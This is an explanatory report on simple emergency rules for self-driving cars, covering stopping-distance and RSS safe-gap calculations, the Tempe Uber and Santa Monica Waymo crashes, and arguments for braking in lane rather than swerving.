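# Simple rules for self-driving cars in emergencies

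## What a self-driving car has to decide in an emergency

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Several companies run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel, so nobody on board can take over when a collision threatens. Suppose one of them is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h, or nearly 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans. The car can brake, steer around the person, or do some of both. Software that people wrote, trained and approved long before determines which it does. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed simple rules for this choice.

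Driverless cars work only within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions their makers designed them for. In late 2026 those domains lie mostly in American and Chinese cities. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長* (2026) counts nearly 6,000 robotaxis in 14 US cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) adds the Middle East as a third centre and mentions recent launches in Europe, South Korea and Singapore. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says in CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) that it operates in more than 15 US cities and provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, with launches planned for London in 2026 and for Madrid and Tokyo in 2027. These counts are rough, since Waymo alone reports more US cities than DIGITIMES counts for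 the whole country.

### From sensor to brake

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into four modules, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. In this case, the list includes a person 20 metres ahead, walking into the lane at about 1.5 metres per second. Prediction estimates what those objects will do over the next few seconds. The pedestrian may keep walking, stop or jump back, and the module estimates how likely each is.

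Planning then works out what the car should do. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the classic scheme, which has three levels. Path planning picks the route to the destination and plays no part in the emergency. Behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as changing lane, overtaking and merging. Motion planning computes the trajectory, which is the car's exact path and its speed at each point. Finally, control converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands and corrects the car when it drifts off the planned path.

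The manoeuvre choice (brake in lane, change lane, pull over) belongs to behaviour planning, in the middle of this sequence, but in practice it is not cleanly separated from path and trajectory planning. *Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) puts the decision to stay in a lane or leave it in the same real-time block as both, and calls the boundaries "quite blurred". For instance, a planner can generate a few hundred candidate trajectories, some braking straight ahead and others swerving, and keep the one with the best score. The scoring then determines the manoeuvre, without a separate instruction to swerve.

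Engineers also disagree about what to call this decision. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) calls the behaviour layer "the strategic level" of driving. SAE International, the standards body behind the widely used levels of driving automation, reserves "strategic" for trip-level functions such as trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020). The legal wording in Law Insider's *Entire dynamic driving task definition* agrees with SAE and classes responding to events and deciding when to change lanes as "tactical". In those terms, the emergency decision would be tactical. This report uses "strategic" to mean the choice of manoeuvre, as distinct from the fine control of brakes and steering.

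Some newer systems do without the separate modules. In end-to-end driving, engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and braking. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a network that maps a camera image, the car's own measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Its engineers determine what the car does about a pedestrian through the driving examples they pick for training, without ever writing it down. Nobody can point to where the network chooses a manoeuvre, which makes a rule harder to insert and check. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists runtime safety assurance, which means keeping such a system safe while it drives, among the field's open problems.

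### How much room the car needs

Whether braking is enough depends on the distance to the pedestrian. A car that brakes to a standstill covers

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes take effect, while the software detects the person, decides to brake and builds up brake pressure. The second term is the distance it covers while braking. With an assumed delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) travels 6.9 metres during the delay and another 12.1 while braking, so it needs about 19 metres to stop.

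Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a small reduction in speed shortens the stop considerably. At 30 km/h the same car stops in about 8.5 metres. The same arithmetic gives the speed of impact when the car has too little room to stop. If a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead of the car at 50 km/h, it hits her at about 29 km/h. If she appears 10 metres ahead, it hits her at 43 km/h. If she appears less than 7 metres ahead, it hits her at the full 50 km/h because the brakes have not begun to act.

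On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo faced almost this situation near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road when a nine-year-old girl crossed quickly between two queued vehicles. The car braked, struck her and stopped in its lane, and she reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, but a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

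The 14 mph figure comes from the company's own model, which it describes as peer-reviewed. The investigators had not determined a cause when they published in March. The gap between 14 mph and 6 mph is at least plausible, because if the car and a human both brake at 8 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about a quarter of a second later to hit someone at 14 mph instead of 6 mph.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, on a stretch with a 25 mph limit. By the stopping formula, if the car had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her with the same delay and braking. This holds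 whatever the exact delay and deceleration were, because 15² is smaller than 17² − 6².

### Critical situations and dilemma situations

A car travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead is in a critical situation, meaning a collision will follow unless the car acts within seconds. The decision is urgent but not ethically difficult. The car needs 19 metres to stop, and braking hard protects the pedestrian and only jolts the passengers. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) makes the same point about the cases in which engineers measure automated cars against models of a competent, careful driver, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. It calls these cases "ethically straightforward" because everyone involved benefits from the car's response.

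If the pedestrian is instead 15 metres away and a cyclist is in the next lane, braking in lane means hitting the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, and swerving means hitting the cyclist. This is a dilemma situation, a critical situation in which every available manoeuvre will harm someone, as far as anyone can tell.

Better sensors will make such cases rarer but will not eliminate them. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car waiting at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect perception and instant reactions, the car could not get out of the way. Goodall calls this an inevitable collision state, a robotics term for a state from which every future trajectory ends in a collision.

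In Goodall's main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car has three options. It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, where it escapes unharmed if the bus swings back, which is unlikely, and otherwise has a severe crash with the bus. The software has only estimates of these outcomes, and it must compare a certain harm with a probable one, affecting different sets of people. Goodall argues that the hardest part is moral, because someone has to decide how bad each outcome is relative to the others.

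Philosophers discussed such choices long before cars could be programmed to make them. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem. In a well-known variant, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the tram but would not push the man, although in both cases one person dies and five are saved, and much of the literature tries to explain the difference. Utilitarians, who rank acts by their total consequences, hold that the driver ought to steer towards the one man. Opponents reply that by steering he takes part in a killing, and that lives are not quantities to add up.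 Dilemma situations on the road share this structure, except that a car's planner cannot predict with certainty who will die. Another reason many automotive engineers regard the puzzle as a distraction is that they would rather have the car drive slowly enough, and keep enough distance, to avoid a collision by braking.

### Why the designers make the moral choice

When a human driver hits someone in an emergency, people seldom ask whether he chose well. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2023) observes that his reaction is usually instinctive, so nobody sees it as a conscious choice. The designers of a self-driving car can't use the same excuse, because they had time to decide how it should react. In Goodall's words, the car's decision is the result of logic "developed and coded months or years ago", and the engineers could run simulations, argue with colleagues and ask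 a lawyer while they developed it.

Their choice also applies to every car that runs the same software. NHTSA estimated that about 3,067 vehicles had the system involved in the Santa Monica crash. An individual driver may never face a dilemma situation in a lifetime of driving. But according to figures reported by CNA, Waymo has logged more than 400 million kilometres of autonomous driving, so a situation that arises once in 10 million kilometres would already have arisen about 40 times. A choice of manoeuvre that applies this widely is a policy, and the public can reasonably ask who adopted it and why.

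Programmers have to decide in advance how a car should crash, in cases they will never see, while a human driver can respond to the actual situation. Goodall counts this as a major disadvantage of automated cars. But a driver with half a second makes little use of what he sees, and Goodall notes that drivers are limited by time pressure, little experience of handling a car at its limits, and a narrow field of vision. Handing control back to a person doesn't solve the problem either, because Goodall thinks it may be unrealistic to expect someone who has stopped watching the road to take over a few seconds before a collision, and a robotaxi has no driver.

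Designers also cannot avoid the choice by leaving dilemma situations out of the software. A planner with no rule for them still outputs a trajectory, so its scoring or training determines the outcome without anyone having examined the moral choice involved.

### What makes an emergency rule simple

Designers can program a self-driving car to calculate, in each emergency, which manoeuvre is expected to cause the least harm. Simplified emergency decision-making instead gives the car a few fixed rules, such as braking hard without leaving the lane. The rules must be few and simple enough for people on the street to predict what the car will do, and precise enough for engineers to test whether the car follows them.

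*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that self-driving cars should all brake and stay in their lane by default, so that other drivers and pedestrians can predict what they will do and adapt. It argues that people will not trust cars that minimise casualties case by case, because nobody can foresee when one will turn towards them to save others. The argument is probably stronger for a driver in the next lane or a cyclist alongside, who can count on the car not to come across, than for a pedestrian already in its path, who has no time to adapt.

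A rule to brake at full force and stay in the lane is easier to test. Engineers can stage a thousand emergencies on a track or in simulation and check whether the car followed it each time. If the car instead computes the best outcome, they can't judge whether it chose correctly until someone has decided how much worse a death is than a broken leg and how much to trust the car's estimates.

Fixed rules can cause problems because machines apply them literally. In Goodall's example, a car programmed never to harm a human could not brake suddenly even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking can give its passengers whiplash. Engineers can add an exception for that, and then another for the next unforeseen case, but Goodall considers this "a somewhat futile task", since new road designs and freak accidents keep creating such cases. Each exception also makes the car a little harder to predict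 and test, and the reason for having a simple rule was to make both easier.

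## How the car recognises that a situation is critical

Engineers who program a car to brake hard in an emergency also have to program the test that triggers the braking. The test compares a measurement, such as the distance to the car ahead, with a threshold. If the threshold triggers braking too late, the car can't prevent the collision. If it triggers braking too early, the car makes emergency stops for harmless objects, and the driver behind may run into it.

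### Time to collision

The simplest measurement is time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach an object if neither changed speed:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 25 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. The calculation requires only the speed and the distance, and road-safety researchers have long used it.

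Time to collision does not account for the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 1.5 seconds away and the car brakes hard after a half-second delay. At 30 km/h, the obstacle is 12.5 metres ahead and the car can stop in 8.5 metres, so it avoids a crash. At 100 km/h, the obstacle is about 42 metres ahead, but the car needs about 62 metres to stop, so it crashes.

Time to collision also misses tailgating. If two cars drive at 50 km/h with 5 metres between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, so no alarm goes off. Yet if the car in front brakes hard, the car behind will almost certainly hit it.

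For this reason engineers often combine time to collision with a minimum gap. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes a research prototype for driver assistance that calculates a risk score from both. The score rises as time to collision falls below a set value, and rises further if the gap is too short for the car's reaction time and braking limits. Faults in the car, such as hot brakes or low tyre pressure, also raise the score. The prototype may take over the controls only if the gap is too short and the calculated benefit of acting exceeds a set margin. Otherwise it advises the driver.

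### A formula for the safe gap

The minimum gap in *DriveMCP* is a simplified version of the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for what a car must do when they are violated. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to express mathematically the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that the model US traffic code requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which engineers must turn into a number.

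RSS gets the number from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind happens to be accelerating, carries on accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The gap is safe if the car behind still stops in time:

safe gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. In the formula, v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rear car's highest acceleration during that time is a, the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards is b_r, and the hardest braking expected from the front car is b_f.

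Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² until then. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s². The terms then work out as follows:

- v_r × ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its original speed before it responds, which is 6.9 metres.
- ½ × a × ρ² is the extra distance it covers because it is accelerating, about 0.3 metres.
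- (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then, 27.7 metres.
- v_f² / (2 × b_f) is the front car's own braking distance, 12.1 metres. The formula subtracts it because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

The safe gap is therefore about 22.8 metres, so the two tailgating cars, 5 metres apart, now fail the test. The first three terms are the ordinary stopping distance with an allowance for acceleration. The formula differs from the stopping formula mainly by subtracting the distance the front car travels.

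A gap of 20 metres would also fail, although the cars will collide only if the front car brakes. Under RSS, a situation counts as "dangerous" well before it becomes critical, so that the car can restore the gap in time.

RSS has a similar formula for the distance to the side. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct themselves, and it requires some space to remain between them. A situation is dangerous only if the gaps along the road and to the side are both too small, because otherwise every car in the next lane would count as a danger.

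### Choosing the numbers

If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap in the example falls from 22.8 metres to 13.6, even though the speeds, the road and the front car are the same.

If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap, a lane moving at 50 km/h carries about 1,800 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,800 with the shorter one. But the shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever it needs to, and it may not be able to with worn tyres or a heavy load.

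Designers face the same choice when they assume how hard the front car can brake. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the expected 8, and the rear car does no better than the formula assumes, the 22.8-metre gap is too short and the rear car hits it at about 16 km/h. Designers could protect against this by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, which removes the last term and increases the safe gap to about 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it treats every moving car as if it were standing still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

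Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes, but deciding how many extra rear-end collisions to accept for another thousand cars an hour is a value judgement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, repeats that the model should permit agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving. It calls both notions "fundamentally *social*", because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

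Recent work has focused on whether the numbers should be fixed. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), parameters that engineers fix at design time are either unsafe or too cautious on the road, because friction and braking ability vary so much. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of other road users, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from how the surrounding traffic has been moving. The aim is to make the model more realistic and less over-cautious.

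However, *VLM-CASE* cites calibration studies in which parameters matched to average human behaviour could be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones. A gap that changes with the car's estimate of road conditions is also harder for other people to predict, and the car can fail in a new way if it estimates friction wrongly.

The response time can also change. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that rely on computers outside the vehicle for part of their driving. If a slow connection adds a tenth of a second to the response time in the 4 m/s² example, the safe gap grows by more than 2 metres.

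So far, standards bodies have mainly specified which assumptions a safety model must contain. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard with a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find and check values for these assumptions in a given situation, but a developer who follows it still has to choose and defend the numbers. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported a newly approved amendment that extends IEEE 2846 to more scenarios and more kinds of road user.

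### What the car must do when the gap is too small

When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except exceed the assumed acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at least as hard as the formula assumes (4 m/s² in the first example) until the gap is safe again. If it is already standing still, it must not move off. The front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum.

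Braking at 4 m/s² is half as strong as hard braking on a dry road, so the proper response is often firm, early braking rather than an emergency stop. A car that is drifting towards another beside it must stop moving sideways. In heavy traffic, the software works out the limit that each nearby vehicle places on the car and applies the strictest one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everybody responds this way and the assumptions hold. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap that is long enough for the response to work. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a machine-checked proof to confirm the result for cars following one another.

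Real drivers break the rules, so RSS adds a further duty. Suppose a driver in the next lane keeps moving into the car's lane. The software projects that driver's current movement forward and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance. If braking or moving over would achieve this, the car must do it, provided that it stays within the acceleration limits and still responds properly to everyone else. RSS therefore allows swerving into an empty lane but not into the path of a cyclist. When no permitted manoeuvre exists, the car only has to continue the proper response and does not have to compare potential victims.

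RSS treats pedestrians similarly, but much depends on who has priority. On a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, and a car must be able to stop at least about half a metre from someone standing in the road. At a crossing where the car has a green light, the car may assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake and let her cross. If she steps out too late for that, RSS holds that the car is not responsible for hitting her, which may be a fair way to assign blame but does not prevent the injury.

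The hardest assumptions concern people the car cannot see. A child might run out from behind any parked vehicle, and a car that always expected one to do so at full speed would have to drive very slowly on every street. RSS therefore lets designers set a maximum speed at which a hidden person can reasonably be expected to emerge. This limit can vary by place, and a higher one near a school would force cars to slow down there. Someone would have to choose the limit for the street outside the school in Santa Monica before RSS could be used to judge whether the Waymo was driving cautiously enough.

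The chip company NVIDIA has proposed a related method called the Safety Force Field. According to D'Amato and colleagues, each road user claims a space on the road, and the car steers and brakes away from states in which these claims would conflict, roughly as if the other vehicles repelled it. The field stays active even when the car has the right of way. But D'Amato and colleagues note that the method does not specifically address other people who behave outside the expected range, which is how many emergencies start.

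### Missed hazards and false alarms

These formulas assume accurate information about the car's surroundings, but the car relies on sensor data that may be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of error. The software can miss an object, report a "ghost" that does not exist, measure a position or speed wrongly, or misread what something means, such as the colour of a traffic light.

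Small errors in estimating an obstacle's position can change how the car must respond. In one example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) detects a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, and its estimate of the vehicle's position is off by 5 metres, or about 3%. If the error is sideways, it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's own lane or beside the road. The car must start braking immediately at 3 m/s² if the vehicle appears to be in its lane, but need not brake hard if it appears to be beside the road.

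The software cannot be certain what an object is. From a camera image, it might estimate a 70% chance that a shape is a pedestrian, a 20% chance that it is a cyclist and a 10% chance that it is a plastic bag. The car needs to classify the object to predict how it will move, because a cyclist will probably continue along the lane, while a pedestrian may cross it. The probabilities become more reliable as more images arrive, but the car is also getting closer to the object.

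Designers therefore have to decide how likely a collision must be before the car brakes. If they consider hitting a person 100 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake once the probability exceeds about 1%. If they consider it 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. A lower threshold detects more real hazards but produces more false alarms.

Even a very low error rate can produce too many false alarms, because the software makes so many decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a planner that decides every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 times an hour. If one decision in 100,000 were a false alarm, the car would make a needless emergency stop about every three hours.

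One remedy for false detections is to wait until several readings in a row agree. Two further readings take 0.2 seconds. In the earlier case of a pedestrian 15 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, that delay would raise the impact speed from 29 km/h to about 37. Waiting would also let some false detections through, because a reflection that produces one will often produce it again a tenth of a second later.

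Another remedy is to use separate sensors, which seldom make the same mistake. But if the car brakes whenever any sensor reports a hazard, it will brake for every false alarm, and if it brakes only when all of them report the hazard, it will fail to brake whenever even one sensor misses it.

A graded response partly avoids this choice. *AuthSim* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, extends RSS to three distances and requires emergency braking only within the shortest. A car using this approach could slow gently for an uncertain object further away, where a false alarm does little harm, and keep full braking for when it has no room left. *DriveMCP*'s two conditions for taking over the controls also limit needless interventions, but if its estimate of the benefit is wrong, it could fail to brake when it should.

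### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, although its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with a driving system that Uber was developing, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how classification errors and a precaution against false alarms together kept the car from braking.

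| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
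| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would normally travel along their lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

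A safe-distance formula would probably not have helped. With the parameters of the second RSS example, a car at this speed must stay about 47 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the car came that close a little over two seconds before the impact. At that moment the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, so the formula would not have triggered braking.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second. Uber had introduced this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. She was looking down,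 and her phone was streaming a video.

When the second was up, the software still did not brake hard. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s². If that could not prevent a collision, the car was only to sound an alert and slow down gradually, not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than it had left. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that with the new limit and no suppression, braking from 1.2 seconds before the crash would have reduced the impact speed to a little under 40 km/h.

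The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, usually because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

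The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system still under development, because errors are to be expected. Uber made this dangerous by also programming the car not to brake when braking would only make a crash less severe, and by relying on one distracted person as the backup.

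Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those tests are weak evidence of how often the software would brake needlessly at 45 mph, the speed the car had been driving in Tempe.

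## The rule to brake hard and not swerve

In Tempe, Uber's software planned to steer around the woman but soon ran out of room. A rule to brake hard and stay in the lane removes the option of steering around someone. Several authors defend such a rule, but they mean different things by it.

Mihály Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, proposes in the magazine *ERCIM News* that a car in an emergency should brake hard and never swerve. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, claims only that a car should brake in a straight line if it will hit something whether or not it swerves. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, would let the car leave its lane only if this puts nobody else at risk.

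Suppose a crate is lying on a fast road and the next lane is empty. Héder's car brakes and may hit the crate, while Lawlor's car changes lane. Davnall's rule does not strictly apply, because swerving would not cause a collision, but she argues that cars should hardly ever swerve even then. If road workers are standing in the next lane, all three cars brake and stay in lane. The authors therefore disagree mainly about whether a car may steer into empty space.

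### A rule that people can learn

Héder starts from contractarianism, the view that moral norms are compromises between people pursuing their own interests. On this view, car makers should propose a rule and ask road users to accept it, instead of searching for the morally correct answer to every dilemma. Héder thinks a compromise should be easier to reach here than on other social issues because people keep changing roles. Someone may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take a robotaxi in the evening, so she has reason to consider the rule from each position.

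His next premise is that the car has too little reliable information to resolve a dilemma. It can't identify objects with certainty, it can only roughly estimate its own uncertainty, and people can fool the neural networks that identify objects. Designers might write a rule for choosing between a group of pedestrians and the car's own passengers, but the car would have to apply it based on a guess about what it had detected.

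Héder also argues that people could exploit a car that swerves. In surveys, most people say that a car should sacrifice one person to save many. If cars did this, someone could kill a passenger by jumping in front of the car, or by tricking its software into detecting people who are not there. A pedestrian trying to escape might also leap the same way the car swerves. According to Héder, people often change their minds when they hear such examples. A prankster could still force a car that only brakes to stop, but he would mostly endanger himself.

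Héder accepts that some people would die whom a human driver might have saved. He expects such deaths to become rarer as people learn what the cars do. He compares this with the arrival of the automobile, when pedestrians gave up parts of the street and got traffic lights in return. Traffic lights work because drivers stop at red even on an empty road, rather than deciding case by case. For the same reason, he wants car makers to publicise the braking rule and follow it as consistently as possible.

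The traffic-light comparison makes this plausible, but Héder has no data on how much people would adapt. Adults who cross the same road every day could learn to leave more room, but a five-year-old chasing a ball will not. The number of deaths the rule would cause also depends on how often a car could steer around something it cannot stop for, which is largely determined by tyre grip.

### Braking and steering use the same grip

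A car can slow down or turn only by pushing against the road through its tyres. While a tyre rolls, the patch of rubber touching the road does not slide, so static friction holds it. If the tyre skids, the weaker kinetic friction acts on it instead. Davnall describes the maximum static friction as a budget for everything the tyres do, so the more of it the car uses to turn, the less it has left for braking.

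She describes the braking and turning forces as simply adding up. In fact they act at right angles, so they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

braking² + lateral acceleration² ≤ grip²

With a grip of 8 m/s², roughly that of a dry road, a car accelerating sideways at 4.8 m/s² can still brake at 6.4 m/s². If the forces simply added up, it could brake at only 3.2 m/s². A moderate swerve therefore reduces braking much less than Davnall's description suggests. A sharp swerve removes most of it, since a car accelerating sideways at 7.7 m/s² can brake at only about 2 m/s².

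If a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and its brakes or steering take effect 10 metres from an obstacle, the half-second delay assumed earlier means the obstacle appeared when it was about 17 metres ahead. The car must move 2 metres sideways to get past it.

If the car only brakes, its speed at the obstacle follows from

impact speed² = speed² − 2 × grip × distance

This gives 193 − 160 = 33, so the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, or about 21 km/h.

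If the car only steers, it reaches the obstacle in 10 / 13.9 = 0.72 seconds. The sideways distance it covers in that time is half the lateral acceleration times the time squared, so it needs

lateral acceleration = 2 × 2 / 0.72² = 7.7 m/s²

The car just gets past, using 7.7 of the 8 m/s² of acceleration available. But it is then moving sideways at about 20 km/h and needs another 2 metres to stop that sideways motion. It ends up about 4 metres to the side, more than the width of most lanes.

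The car could also brake at 6.4 m/s² while steering at 4.8 m/s². It would again just clear the obstacle, passing it at about 33 km/h with no grip to spare.

If the software has overestimated the grip, a car that steers can hit the obstacle much faster than one that brakes. If the real figure is 7 m/s² and not 8, the braking car hits the obstacle at 26 km/h instead of 21. The steering car moves only 1.8 metres to the side and clips the obstacle at almost 50 km/h, and no combination of braking and steering would get it past.

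### When steering needs less room than braking

The shortest distance at which braking can avoid an obstacle is the braking part of the stopping formula, speed² / (2 × grip). For steering, the shortest distance is

steering distance = speed × √(2 × sideways movement / grip)

With 2 metres of sideways movement and a grip of 8 m/s², the square root comes to 0.71 seconds. Moving 2 metres to the side takes this long at any speed, so steering distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square. The two are equal when

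speed = 2 × √(2 × sideways movement × grip) = 2 × √32 = 11.3 m/s

That is about 41 km/h. Below this speed, the car needs less room to stop than to steer clear, and above it stopping takes more room than steering.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 41 km/h | about 8 m | about 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |
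| 120 km/h | 69.4 m | 23.6 m |

At 50 km/h, an obstacle must be between 9.8 and 12.1 metres away for steering to avoid a collision that braking can't. The car covers those 2.3 metres in less than a fifth of a second. At 100 km/h, this range is almost 29 metres long. A rule never to swerve therefore reduces the car's ability to avoid collisions only slightly in a city, but much more on a fast road with an empty lane alongside.

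These figures are for a car modelled as a point, on a level road with the same grip everywhere, where the full force acts at once. They leave out the room the car needs to straighten up after passing the obstacle. Most of these simplifications favour steering. If the steering took a tenth of a second longer than the brakes to take effect, the car would travel another 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, more than half of the 2.3-metre band.

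The 41 km/h figure also depends on the obstacle and the road. The speed at which steering becomes better rises to about 50 km/h if the car has to move 3 metres sideways, and falls to 29 km/h if 1 metre is enough. It is also 29 km/h for a 2-metre movement on a slippery road with a grip of 4 m/s². Steering has its largest theoretical advantage on slippery roads, where the car's estimate of the grip is also most likely to be wrong.

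### How well the physics supports Davnall

In Davnall's case, both paths end in a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with one pedestrian 10 metres ahead and another level with her in the next lane. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the first pedestrian at 21 km/h. If it swerves, it hits the second at about 33 km/h if it brakes as hard as it can while swerving, or at nearly 50 km/h if it only steers.

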